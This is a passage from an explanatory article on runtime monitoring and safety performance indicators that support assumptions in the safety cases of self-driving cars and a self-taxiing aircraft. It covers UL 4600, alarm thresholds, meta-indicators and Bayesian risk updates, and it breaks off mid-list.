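# Runtime monitoring as support for aggressive assumptions in safety cases, from testing to full production

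## Safety cases, assumptions and the idea of checking them in use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice began in Britain after inquiries into several disasters in the petrochemical industry, and developers of self-driving cars and other autonomous systems have since adopted it. Every safety case rests on assumptions, and developers of an autonomous system cannot fully check some of them until the system is in service. They can wait, assume the worst, or make a more favourable assumption and measure in operation whether it holds. This measurement is called runtime monitoring, and it may cover the system, its surroundings or its operators, on board one vehicle or across a fleet.

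Older forms of certification ask developers to follow a prescribed process and hand over prescribed evidence. The weakness, as the computer scientist John Rushby observed in *Runtime Certification* (2008), is that the claims and the argument stay largely implicit. An aircraft software team may deliver excellent test coverage figures without anyone having written down what the figures are supposed to establish. A safety case puts that on paper. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, worked through one for the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. Cut down to four lines, with an invented test result, it looks like this:

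- Claim: the car detects pedestrians reliably enough to drive in the city.
- Argument: a detector that performs well enough in sufficient, realistic tests will perform well enough on the street.
- Evidence: in tests the detector met 3,000 pedestrians and missed none.
- Assumption: the streets, the light and the car's equipment in service match those in the tests.

If an assumption fails, the test results are still true but no longer relevant. Rushby writes this dependence on assumptions as a theorem, A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, which means that the system S meets the requirement R given the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. Doubts that a word like "presumably" might otherwise obscure become separate statements, which engineers can examine and sometimes check while the system runs. A false assumption removes the guarantee but does not prove R false. A car may still meet R, perhaps because the assumption made no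 difference on that trip.

### Why some assumptions stay open

Serious crashes are rare, so demonstrating a low crash rate takes a great deal of driving. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles, a developer needs about 300 million miles without one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2017) that testing long enough to establish very high dependability is generally impractical. Even the 300 million figure makes testing look more adequate than it is, because the calculation assumes that failures are random and independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argued in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that some failures are neither, so brute-force testing is likely to miss important unusual cases.

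An assumption that is true when a system enters service can also become false later. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list ways this can happen with the object detector: the camera drifts, someone fits a different sensor or processor, or a software update replaces the version that the engineers tested. *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance from the University of York, gives the example of visual sensors that need a minimum level of light. Developers cannot establish before release that there will always be enough light.

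Machine learning adds its own difficulty because a trained component has no design that an engineer can read and trace back to a requirement. Koopman wrote in 2017 that developers usually know what such a component will do with an input it has already seen, but that for at least some other inputs they can find out only by trying them. Koopman and colleagues imagine a car whose software has learned, from an accidental pattern in its training data, to use shirt colour to predict whether a person will step into the road. Test planners would have no reason to vary shirt colour.

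### Conservative and aggressive assumptions

In the earlier example, the camera detected all 3,000 test pedestrians. A camera that missed one pedestrian in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. The test therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and a developer who writes that figure into the safety case makes a conservative assumption. An aggressive assumption is more favourable than the available evidence can establish with the confidence normally wanted. An example is a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000. This may well be true, and a camera that good would pass the same test about three times in four, but the developer would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss to establish the figure at 95% confidence.

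The conservative figure may force the developer to lower the car's speed, add a sensor or postpone the service to guard against a danger that may not exist. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat start from the same problem. They note that it is sometimes impractical to wait for high-quality evidence from a system's operational life, so developers must rely on what they have. Jaradat and Punnekkat's remedy is to verify the design assumptions at runtime.

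A fleet in operation supplies evidence quickly. If 100 cars each meet 30 pedestrians a day, the fleet reaches its 30,000 encounters in ten days. The operator should see about three misses at the hoped-for rate of 1 in 10,000, and about thirty at 1 in 1,000. An alarm set at ten misses would go off falsely in about one in 900 such periods, and would almost always go off if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. The caveat about independence applies here too, because if the camera mainly missed people in wheelchairs, the total could stay below ten while those people were in severe danger.

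The reasoning used in later cases has four parts. The developer accepts the favourable assumption, measures whatever would show it to be false, limits exposure until enough evidence has come in, and decides in advance what to do if the measurements contradict the assumption. Exposure is the number of trips, miles or hours in which a harmful event (a mishap) could occur. An assumption that stays in the safety case only on these terms is a provisional assumption.

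Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's worked example includes both measurement and a response, but its assumption is less aggressive. The operator counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet and investigates once the rate exceeds the rate in testing by 10%. The detector performed well above its requirement in testing, so a fleet at this threshold still meets the requirement. An aggressive assumption uses up some of that margin in advance, which leaves less room between the threshold and real danger.

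When the alarm goes off, the cars' operator looks for the cause and for other parts of the safety case that depend on the same claim. The operator may then rebut the alarm by showing, for example, that other sensors detected the pedestrians or that the misses came from freak conditions unlikely to recur. If it can't, it keeps the cars out of certain environments, lowers their speed or, in the extreme case, takes the fleet off the road. Rebuttals are legitimate, since thresholds can be wrong. But a company with cars on the road and customers waiting will be tempted to rebut alarms, which is the best reason for deciding on the response before seeing the data.

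### Five conditions

Whether monitoring can carry an aggressive assumption depends on the particular assumption and the particular monitor. Five conditions have to hold:

1. The violation is observable.
2. It shows before serious harm.
3. The response is fast enough.
4. The exposure until then is tolerable.
5. The monitor does not fail together with what it monitors.

Assumptions turn out to be impossible to observe directly more often than one might expect. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made what Rushby calls wild excursions. The unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure assumed at most one. Monitoring that assumption directly would have required a reliable way to tell which accelerometers were faulty, and Rushby remarks that fault tolerance would be easy if engineers always had one. Engineers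 can instead record how the software behaves during testing and raise an alarm when it departs from that pattern. The alarm may indicate a real error or just a situation that nobody tested.

Engineers also have to phrase the assumption so that a measurement can contradict it. An hour without the pumps running contradicts "the fuel pumps run at least once an hour", but no measurement can contradict "the fuel pumps will eventually run", because they could still run later.

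Lagging indicators, such as collision counts, bear directly on safety but measure harm only after it has happened. Leading indicators measure earlier warning signs, such as near misses or undetected pedestrians. A count of missed detections is useful only if misses lead to collisions, and the developer has to argue for that link separately.

An immediate response to a fault can be worse than the fault itself, as Rushby illustrates with American Airlines Flight 903. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a major upset when the display system registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second. The designers had classed such a value as implausible, so the system reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments when they most needed them.

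How much exposure is tolerable depends on what else protects people in the meantime. In the camera example, the alarm is set at ten misses, so the fleet's cameras have to miss ten pedestrians before anyone investigates. Those pedestrians face little risk if a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detects them, but if the cars rely on cameras alone, they go undetected.

The last condition applies to the lidar because the operator probably also relies on it to learn of the misses. If both sensors miss a pedestrian in the same fog, the miss goes unrecorded and the measured miss rate is too low. Koopman and colleagues list the assumption that different kinds of sensor fail independently among the common mistakes in safety arguments. They also describe a simpler example, in which the safety driver (the person who sits in a test car to take over when the automation fails) has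 an emergency button whose signal passes through the computer the driver is trying to switch off. Rushby describes a related failure in an aircraft. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in charge could not send its commands. The backup systems would have taken over if both computers had been reported as failed, but they relied on the computers themselves for that report.

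### On-board monitors and fleet indicators

Monitoring can mean two different things. One is a mechanism in the vehicle. In 2017 Koopman proposed drawing boundaries, which he called safety envelopes, around the states in which the car is safe, and having the car carry out a failsafe action, such as stopping, when it enters an unsafe state. The other is a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold that belongs to one claim in the safety case. Koopman, crediting Aaron Kane as co-author, separated the two in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Suppose the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. When a car has such an incident, there may be nothing for that car to do, and it takes the record of the whole fleet to tell whether the incident was the one allowed or part of a trend.

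A car can stop itself while the safety case remains sound, since the case may have included such stops. An indicator can also cross its threshold while every car is driving normally, and then the people responsible for the argument have to act. The operator can use the number of automatic stops as an indicator. If cars stop themselves far more often than the safety case assumed, something in the argument is wrong even though each stop worked.

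### Testing, pilot and production

Autonomous systems usually reach the public by stages. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016) recommended phased deployment, in which developers relax the limits on operation one step at a time. The boundaries between stages vary from company to company, but the typical pattern for self-driving cars is roughly this:

| | Testing | Pilot | Production |
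|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A safety driver in the car | Often nobody at the wheel; staff follow a few cars remotely | Nobody at the wheel; remote staff support many cars |
| Scale | A few cars | Tens to hundreds of cars | Hundreds to thousands of cars |
| Variety of conditions | Routes and weather that the developer picks | One limited area | Several cities, all seasons |
| Updates | Frequent, with a driver as backup | Frequent, without that backup | Regular, and each one reaches a large fleet |

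Removing the safety driver removes both a monitor and a means of response. *Proven In Use* (Koopman et al., 2019) compares the driver to training wheels. The developer argues that enough safe operation with a driver justifies operation without one, but this argument holds only if the new conditions resemble the old ones in every way that matters for safety. As a warning, the paper cites the Ariane 5 rocket, whose first flight failed after its builders reused a navigation system because of its record in the Ariane 4.

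A larger fleet gathers evidence faster, but it also misses more pedestrians while the company responds to an alarm. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each meeting 30 pedestrians a day, gathers in eight hours the 30,000 encounters that took the 100-car pilot ten days. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the company needs a week to act after the alarm, the pilot fleet misses about 21 more people in that week and the production fleet about 630. A delay that was acceptable in the pilot may therefore be unacceptable in production, even with the same camera and monitor.

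Regulators' schemes also include monitoring. The lifecycle in HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) has four stages: pre-approval engineering, approval of the vehicle type, approval of the deployment, and in-service monitoring, which is partly meant to validate the safety case's assumptions. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) would make approval conditional on the company uploading detailed driving data, partly because a statistically accurate collection of traffic scenarios takes so long to build that it will most probably be incomplete when deployment begins.

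### Where the idea came from

In 2008, Rushby proposed writing the assurance case (his more general term for a safety case) so that its assumptions are explicit, then generating monitors from them. He cautioned that runtime methods should not replace assurance before deployment. He wanted them mostly for circumstances not anticipated during certification, which is a more modest purpose than letting a developer assume more at the start.

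Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, treated the safety case as something engineers maintain throughout a system's life, and illustrated the idea with an example from aviation. This broke with an older attitude, which held that an argument needing updates after operation was invalid to begin with (summarised in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023). The older attitude has some merit, because if an aggressive assumption turns out false, the system has run for a while on a false premise. The safety case therefore has to show beforehand that this would be tolerable.

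Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, proposed that developers check assumptions in stages, using each more realistic kind of test to check those of the less realistic kind. A track test, for example, would probe the simplifications in a simulator rather than repeat its results. Their phased plan includes a "driver test", monitoring over the vehicle's lifecycle and explicit management of the uncertainty that remains after validation. Service on public roads fits naturally into this plan as the most realistic test. However, the paper's abstract does not mention aggressive assumptions or propose that monitoring could justify one. Jaradat and Punnekkat come closer to proposing this.

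*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) reports that the need to monitor the safety cases of autonomous systems was broadly accepted by then, but that nobody had set out an explicit argument for how monitors keep a safety case valid. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes labels inside the safety case that let software identify which assumptions have a monitor and which claims still need evidence. The monitors remain fairly crude. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that they typically report only whether a constraint is violated, and seldom quantify how confident anyone should now be about the probability of failure. An operator whose indicator has crossed its threshold therefore knows that the safety argument is no longer fully supported, but usually has to estimate by other means how much more likely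 a crash has become.

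## UL 4600: indicators tied to the claims of a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision, introduced safety performance indicators (SPIs) to self-driving. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition on 1 April 2020. UL Standards & Engagement, which now maintains the standard, added guidance for driverless trucks in the third and current edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023).

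UL 4600 concerns the quality of the safety argument and contains no test that a car passes or fails. As Koopman put it in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product." Much of the text consists of prompts, points for a safety case to address, graded from mandatory to recommended. UL considers its requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient. The standard also assumes that nobody supervises the car, so it offers no way to judge how well a safety driver pays attention. A company that still tests with safety drivers has to support that part of its case by other means.

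### Metric, evidence, threshold, claim

UL 4600 defines an SPI as a metric, supported by evidence, that is compared with a threshold to "condition a claim in a safety case". The metric can describe the car (for example, missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles) or the company (for example, maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs). "Supported by evidence" means that the values come from measurement, so a failure rate calculated from a data sheet does not count.

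Engineers need a threshold to know when a metric calls for action. A camera that misses 1% of the objects in front of it may be acceptable in a slow shuttle whose lidar and radar can detect what the camera misses, but alarming in a fast car that relies on the camera alone. By choosing a threshold, engineers commit to how well the camera must perform in their particular vehicle.

The claim matters for a similar reason. If no claim in the safety case depends on how smoothly a car corners, a month of jerkier cornering gives the safety engineers nothing to re-examine, even though passengers care about smoothness and jerky cornering may correlate with a higher crash rate. Koopman and Kane class such measures as key performance indicators (KPIs), which managers use to follow a product's progress.

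Other industries use the term SPI more loosely. In the Federal Transit Administration's *Safety Performance Indicators and Targets*, guidance for American public transport, an SPI is any data point that an agency monitors, such as the number of fires that force people to evacuate a station. Under UL 4600, that count would be an SPI only if the agency tied it to a claim, such as "the wiring in our stations is sound", and set the number of fires at which it would stop relying on that claim.

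SPIs and ordinary evidence both involve measured numbers and thresholds, but *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes them by purpose. Developers generally collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, whereas they use an SPI to detect that the claim might be false. In the earlier camera example, the 3,000 test pedestrians are evidence and the fleet's running count of missed pedestrians is an SPI.

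UL 4600 also requires companies to record which version of the car each value belongs to. If a fleet meets 20,000 pedestrians with one version of its software and 10,000 with the next, the company has data from 10,000 encounters on the new version, not 30,000.

The definition treats a crossed threshold as proof that the claim is false. But *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* points out that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within bounds, as with the camera that mainly misses people in wheelchairs.

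### Failures that backup systems hide

Some of the most useful SPIs concern faults that a passenger would never notice. Koopman gives the example of a car whose designers assumed that its internal network would corrupt one data packet in a million. In service it corrupts one in ten. The car may still drive normally, because it checks each packet and discards the corrupted ones, but no check is perfect. If the check misses one corrupted packet in 65,000 and the network carries 1,000 packets a second, a corrupted packet gets through about every eleven minutes, rather than about once in two years as the designers expected.

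Koopman also describes a car with two computers, either of which can take over when the other crashes. The safety case assumes that each computer crashes once a year, but one of them is crashing every ten minutes. Someone could ride in the car all day without noticing. Suppose a restart takes 30 seconds, the cars run around the clock and the two computers crash independently. If the assumption held, a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have both computers in the same car down at the same time about once in 500 years. With one bad computer in every car, this would happen about 100 times a year. Counting individual crashes would reveal the problem within the first hour.

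Missed detections are harder to count, since a car cannot log a pedestrian it has not detected. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, accept that engineers cannot directly measure the probability of a missed detection while a car is driving. They suggest substitutes, such as the detection software's estimate of its uncertainty, or the weather and the time of day.

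Koopman's solution is to compare sensors. A car might have three kinds of sensor and act on what the majority detect. If two detect a pedestrian and the third does not, the car still behaves safely, and its software can log the third sensor's miss. Engineers can then see how often each sensor fails and whether it fails on particular kinds of object.

A pedestrian whom all three sensors miss still does not appear in the log. The comparison also goes wrong if only the radar detects a pedestrian, because the log will then record the radar's detection as a false alarm. An operator can recover some of these cases afterwards, because a pedestrian who first appears in the log ten metres ahead of the car must already have been nearby a second earlier. *Automated Vehicle Safety Update* (Koopman, 2021) lists the rate of correlated failures across several sensors as a separate SPI.

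Surprises and recoveries are worth counting too. If the car's classification of an object keeps switching between two types, that suggests the car has met something it was not trained to handle, even if it avoids the object. Recoveries matter because a safety case may assume that the car's emergency fallback works 99% of the time. If it works only 90% of the time, ten times as many emergencies go unhandled as the safety case assumed.

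### An alarm for a rare event

Faults such as computer crashes happen often enough that a large discrepancy is obvious within hours. Serious collisions are much rarer, and chance makes their number hard to interpret. Suppose the safety case allows one serious collision per 100 million km. A fleet that meets this limit on average will sometimes have two or three in that distance by chance, so the company sets its alarm at four.

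If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k collisions is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. A fleet that keeps to its budget has λ = 1, so the probability of three or fewer collisions is e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 98%. The alarm therefore sounds wrongly about 2% of the time. The same calculation gives the chance of an alarm for other collision rates and other alarm levels:

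| True collision rate | Alarm at 2 | Alarm at 3 | Alarm at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Twice the budget | 59% | 32% | 14% |
| Five times the budget | 96% | 88% | 73% |
| Ten times the budget | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

An alarm at four detects a tenfold excess 99% of the time. It detects a doubling only 14% of the time, although a doubling would mean that half of the fleet's serious collisions exceeded what the safety case allowed. Lowering the alarm to two would catch the doubling more often than not, but a fleet with nothing wrong would then set off the alarm in a quarter of such periods. Staff who see that many false alarms will get used to explaining them away.

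At a 2% false-alarm rate, a safety case with 50 indicators of this kind would produce about one false alarm per 100 million km. A crossed threshold therefore cannot prove that a claim about a rate is false, even if the definition implies that it does. It is strong evidence, and the company has to investigate it.

More driving makes the alarm more reliable, but the distance takes years to accumulate. With an alarm at 25 collisions in 1.6 billion km, the chance of a false alarm stays at about 2%, and the company detects a doubling of the collision rate about 91% of the time. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day needs more than seven years to cover that distance, and the company will have replaced the software many times by then. A pilot fleet of 100 such cars needs almost 14 years to cover even the first 100 million km.

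Such an indicator gives very little evidence of safety early on, even if it records no events. A fleet with ten times the allowed collision rate still has about a 90% chance of completing its first million kilometres without a serious collision. Wagner and Carlan want every SPI to be within its threshold when a service begins, but they note that confidence in this result is low then because there is so little data.

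### From warning signs to injuries

UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators provide data much faster. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses for every serious collision. If the fleet stays within its budget, it has about one near miss per million km, so the company can expect 16 in the 16 million km that the 3,000 cars cover in 27 days. With an alarm at 25 near misses, the company can detect a doubling of the near-miss rate as reliably as it could detect a doubling of the collision rate with 1.6 billion km of collision data.

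All of this depends on the ratio of near misses to serious collisions staying at 100 to 1. An update could stop the cars from passing too close to parked vans but make them slower to brake for children. If near misses fell by half while serious collisions doubled, the ratio would drop to 25 to 1, but the indicator would show an improvement.

UL 4600 therefore highly recommends that companies compare predictions from their leading indicators with later results from the lagging ones, and recalibrate. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) similarly advises organisations in its industry to revisit their metrics if the leading ones improve greatly over time and the lagging ones do not. A pilot fleet can't do much of this because it has hardly any lagging data. Until the fleet has driven much further, the link between leading indicators and harm has to rest mainly on engineering analysis.

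*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) contains such an analysis. It describes the approach behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives the car in some motorway traffic and may ask the driver to take over. For a dangerous situation that arises from time to time, the framework multiplies four factors:

injuries per hour = situations per hour × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

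Each probability is conditional on the preceding step having happened. In an example with illustrative figures, the car ahead swings around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane, which happens once in 50 hours of driving. If the automated car fails to react, it always hits the stopped vehicle, and one such collision in ten causes a serious injury. The developer allows one serious injury per billion hours from this situation. The automated car may therefore fail to react in at most one encounter in two million.

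Two million encounters are too many to stage on a test track. The example avoids the need for them by using three mostly independent channels, based on radar, camera and lidar. The car brakes when at least two of them request it. If each channel fails independently with probability p, the probability that two or more fail together is about 3p². The limit of one in two million therefore allows each channel to fail about once in 2,500 encounters.

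A fleet operator can measure that. If 1,000 cars each drive five hours a day, together they meet 100 partly blocked lanes a day. At the limit, each channel fails about once every 25 days across the fleet, and the operator can log these failures by comparing the channels. Two channels should fail together only about once in 55 years, which is too rare to serve as a warning.

The aggressive assumption is now that the channels fail independently. If the camera and the lidar share one in a hundred of their failures, for example because of low sun or spray, they fail together about once in 250,000 encounters. This is eight times the allowed rate, yet each channel's own failure rate is unchanged. The operator therefore needs a separate indicator for shared failures and a way to find those that the comparison logs wrongly.

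Wagner and Carlan represent such links as a fault tree, which shows how smaller failures combine into a loss such as a collision with a pedestrian, and attach SPIs to its parts. Lagging SPIs belong to claims near the top of the safety case and leading SPIs to claims deeper down. A developer who accepts a favourable claim near the top can use the tree to find which smaller failures would give the earliest warning. Later work on a self-taxiing aircraft produced methods for deriving monitors from the safety case's argument.

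### The argument for relying on indicators

In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Daniel Ratiu and three colleagues treated the reliance on SPIs as a safety argument in its own right. Ratiu and two of the others worked at Volkswagen companies. They divided the argument into three tasks for the company: defining suitable indicators, collecting and analysing their violations, and responding.

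The main requirement in defining SPIs is to have enough lagging ones to register every incident and near miss at the level of the whole car, and enough leading ones to predict losses while there is still time to act. When an SPI is violated, engineers look for the root cause, and how quickly they must find it depends on how much the fleet is driving. They can respond by changing the operation, for example by closing an area to the cars or shortening maintenance intervals. They can also change the car's software and training data, or the safety case and its indicators.

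Ratiu and colleagues then attacked their own argument and listed eleven challenges. Most come down to three worries:

- Coverage is incomplete. A large safety case has too many claims for engineers to monitor them all, and even a monitored claim can fail in a way that its SPI does not register.
- Prediction is weak. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the chosen leading SPIs will foreshadow the losses that actually occur.
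- The response comes too late. A loss may happen before the engineers finish their analysis, or the restrictions they impose may not be enough.

In reply they proposed "meta-SPIs", monitors that check whether the indicators work. One registers any loss that occurs without an earlier violation lower in the safety case. If a car hits a cyclist while every indicator of detection, planning and braking is within its threshold, the set of indicators has a gap. This monitor finds the gap only after someone may already have been hurt. A related one is more useful because it also reacts when a higher-level SPI, such as a count of near misses, crosses its threshold without an earlier violation at a lower level.

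Another meta-SPI detects when an indicator is violated again before engineers have finished analysing earlier violations. If an analysis takes five days, engineers can easily keep up with a pilot fleet of 100 cars that produces one violation a month. A fleet of 3,000 cars with the same fault rate produces one a day, so a backlog builds within the first week. Ratiu and colleagues call for immediate contingency measures in this situation. This meta-SPI does not require an accident to occur, and it measures the company's ability to respond, which tends to fall behind as a fleet grows.

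Another monitor checks whether violations continue after the company introduces a fix. If the cars still brake for the same shadows after an update meant to prevent this, the diagnosis was probably wrong.

Meta-SPIs have the same problem one level up. They also need thresholds and can react only to what the company records. If no SPI at any level registers a danger, no meta-SPI will either until there is a loss. Ratiu and colleagues called their set of meta-SPIs incomplete and left its validation to future work. No field trial seems to have followed by late 2026.

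### Use in 2025 and 2026

SPIs have spread through the industry. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, claims in its safety case that it measures and analyses SPIs and uses them to monitor safety, and its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) has a section on them. The robotaxi developer Motional uses the term in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026). Gatik, which delivers goods for retailers such as Walmart, builds its safety case framework on UL 4600. Regulators are also adopting monitoring after deployment. A United Nations forum included it in the global framework for automated driving that it adopted in June 2026, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026).

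Edge Case, the engineering firm where Wagner and Carlan developed their framework, spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case against UL 4600 and other guidance. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reported that the firm found the case well structured and actively maintained. Aurora hired Edge Case, according to the announcement on Business Wire. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora stated that he had no part in choosing the project or reviewing its findings. The review covered the argument, its upkeep and a sample of the evidence, but did not establish whether an indicator has ever exposed a false assumption in time to prevent a crash.

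*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives an example of how such monitoring could work. A dedicated team works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in a customer fleet. A car performs this manoeuvre to bring itself to safety when it can't continue normally. If unexpected clusters of incidents appear in a region or on a stretch of road, preset criteria require the system to be shut down there immediately. Such a scheme can give warning before anyone is hurt. For the monitoring of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, the paper reports only that all parameters are within the expected norms, and it gives no figures that an outsider could check.

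Schubert and colleagues assume that the industry has defined processes for choosing indicators, but they know of none that are public.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn an indicator's results into a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. The researchers tested it on software that detects construction cones. In earlier tests the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. While the car drives, the monitor examines video frames in groups of ten and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones in a frame. With r clean frames and s violations, the method assigns r/(r+s+2) to belief that the indicator's condition holds, s/(r+s+2) to disbelief and the remaining 2/(r+s+2) to uncertainty.

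Ten clean frames give a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief. If three of the ten are violations, belief drops to 0.58 and disbelief rises to 0.25. The method combines these values with the existing confidence in the safety claim. That confidence grows slowly after clean frames and falls at once after a violation.

The test took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known, but a car on a real road has no such record to check its detections against. Herd and colleagues also expect that thresholds may need extensive tuning in real applications. For example, a detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate their own threshold, so confidence in a claim based on a 95.66% detection rate would keep rising.

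## An aircraft that taxis itself: choosing what to monitor and revising the argument

Engineers cannot tell how much more dangerous a system has become just from seeing an indicator cross its threshold. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links indicators to a risk model so that engineers can calculate the change in risk. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway's centreline while taxiing.

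A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a conventional controller steers it. Together they have to limit the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway's. If they fail badly enough, the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

Denney and Pai examine one scenario, in which the aircraft taxis at 25 knots (about 46 km/h) on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without crosswind. They draw it as a bow tie diagram, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and the harm on the right. The hazard is that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than its limits allow. The diagram includes two of the many possible causes, a controller malfunction and centreline markings that the sensors can't detect.

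Five barriers stand between causes and harm. Four are meant to keep the aircraft from straying: runtime monitoring, a switch to another controller, redundancy and "perception failover", which disengages the neural network. The fifth, emergency braking, is meant to stop the aircraft once it has strayed.

Each barrier has an integrity, the probability that it works. In the simplest version of the risk model, a cause leads to harm only if every barrier in its way fails, so the model multiplies the probability of the cause by each barrier's probability of failure. Denney and Pai's baseline chance of running off the side is about 1.6 in 100,000 (1.5998 × 10⁻⁵). All their numbers are illustrative.

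### From the risk model to an indicator

A safety target converts easily into an indicator. If the target is at most one overrun per million taxi operations, the indicator is the number of overruns in a million operations. Denney and Pai use this target only to illustrate the conversion, and it does not fit their risk estimates. But overruns are a lagging indicator, so the barriers need indicators too.

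In the example, the neural network disengages properly in 24 of 32 assumed flight tests and fails to in the other 8, so the estimated integrity of perception failover is 24/32, or 75%. Denney and Pai describe the uncertainty about this estimate with a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8), which shows how plausible each possible success rate is given these results. Its standard deviation is about 7.5 percentage points.

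To be conservative, the indicator requires a success rate at least one standard deviation above the mean, or about 82.5%. That is roughly eight successes in ten taxi operations, so the indicator allows at most two failures.

This threshold is stricter than the risk estimate requires. The baseline relies on a barrier integrity of only 75%, but a barrier with exactly that integrity would fail three or more times in ten operations about 47% of the time. Applying the same ratio to more data makes alarms more likely, because the barrier would fail more than 20 times in 100 operations about 85% of the time. An operator who adopted this indicator would have to improve the barrier or expect frequent alarms.

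### What ten taxi operations change

Suppose the airport wants to get more aircraft through, so the operator lets the neural network stay in control for longer after the aircraft starts to deviate. Denney and Pai insist that the operator keep counting failures against the original requirement. Otherwise, late disengagements would no longer count as failures once the operator permitted them.

In the example, the barrier then fails in four of ten operations. Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule for updating a beta distribution, which is to add the new successes and failures to the old ones:

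Beta(24, 8) → Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12)

The mean falls from 75% to 30/42, or 71.4%. The failures also raise the estimated chance that the markings are hidden, because the barrier would not have been needed if the neural network had detected them. Denney and Pai start from Beta(10, 190), a 5% chance, and after four occurrences in ten operations update it to Beta(14, 196), or 6.7%.

With both changes, the risk model gives an overrun probability of 2.386 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing this by the baseline gives a risk ratio of 1.49, so the estimated risk has risen by about half. The scenario stays in the "low" category of the aviation risk matrix, which sorts risks into broad categories. Denney and Pai take this as a sign that the change may be acceptable, but the ratio shows an upward trend that is too small to change the category.

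Next, the operator tolerates larger deviations before emergency braking starts, and the integrity of the braking falls to 96%. The overrun probability rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is fifteen times the baseline and above the approved level. This change alone causes a tenfold increase, which implies that braking failed about 0.4% of the time before it and fails 4% of the time after it. The operator could easily miss the increase, because 1,000 taxi operations at this risk would pass without an overrun about 79% of the time.

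Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of margin "practical drift". Each relaxation improves the service and no accident follows, so the next relaxation looks safe. They suggest plotting the risk ratio over time and using its slope as an indicator.

The result also depends heavily on how engineers count operations. The update counts the six operations without a failure as successes for the barrier, but not as operations with hidden markings. If the markings were visible in those six, nothing tested the barrier, and it failed four times out of four. If they were hidden in all ten, the estimate for hidden markings should rise further. Assuming the risks from the two causes add up, the risk ratio would be about 1.7 in one case and 2.1 in the other, instead of 1.49. An operator therefore has to log how often each barrier was needed as well as how often it failed.

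If the markings were hidden in only 5% of operations, they would be hidden in four or more operations out of ten in only about one in a thousand sets of ten. Yet the Bayesian update raises the estimate only from 5% to 6.7%, because the prior has the weight of 200 earlier observations. An engineer should ask whether those observations came from similar runways and weather.

### Keeping the indicators and the argument consistent

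As engineers add indicators and change barriers, the measurements can stop matching the safety argument. The argument might rely on a 5% chance that markings are hidden, even though nobody tracks how often that happens, or the operator might collect braking data that no claim uses.

To prevent this, Denney and Pai give the argument the same structure as the risk model, starting from the harm and working back to the causes. The risk of an overrun is acceptable if the barriers work as well as stated and the causes are as rare as stated. Each of these statements gets an indicator.

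They express consistency with two mappings. F extracts the indicators from an argument, and G builds a skeleton argument around a set of indicators. The requirements are:

- G followed by F returns the original indicators.
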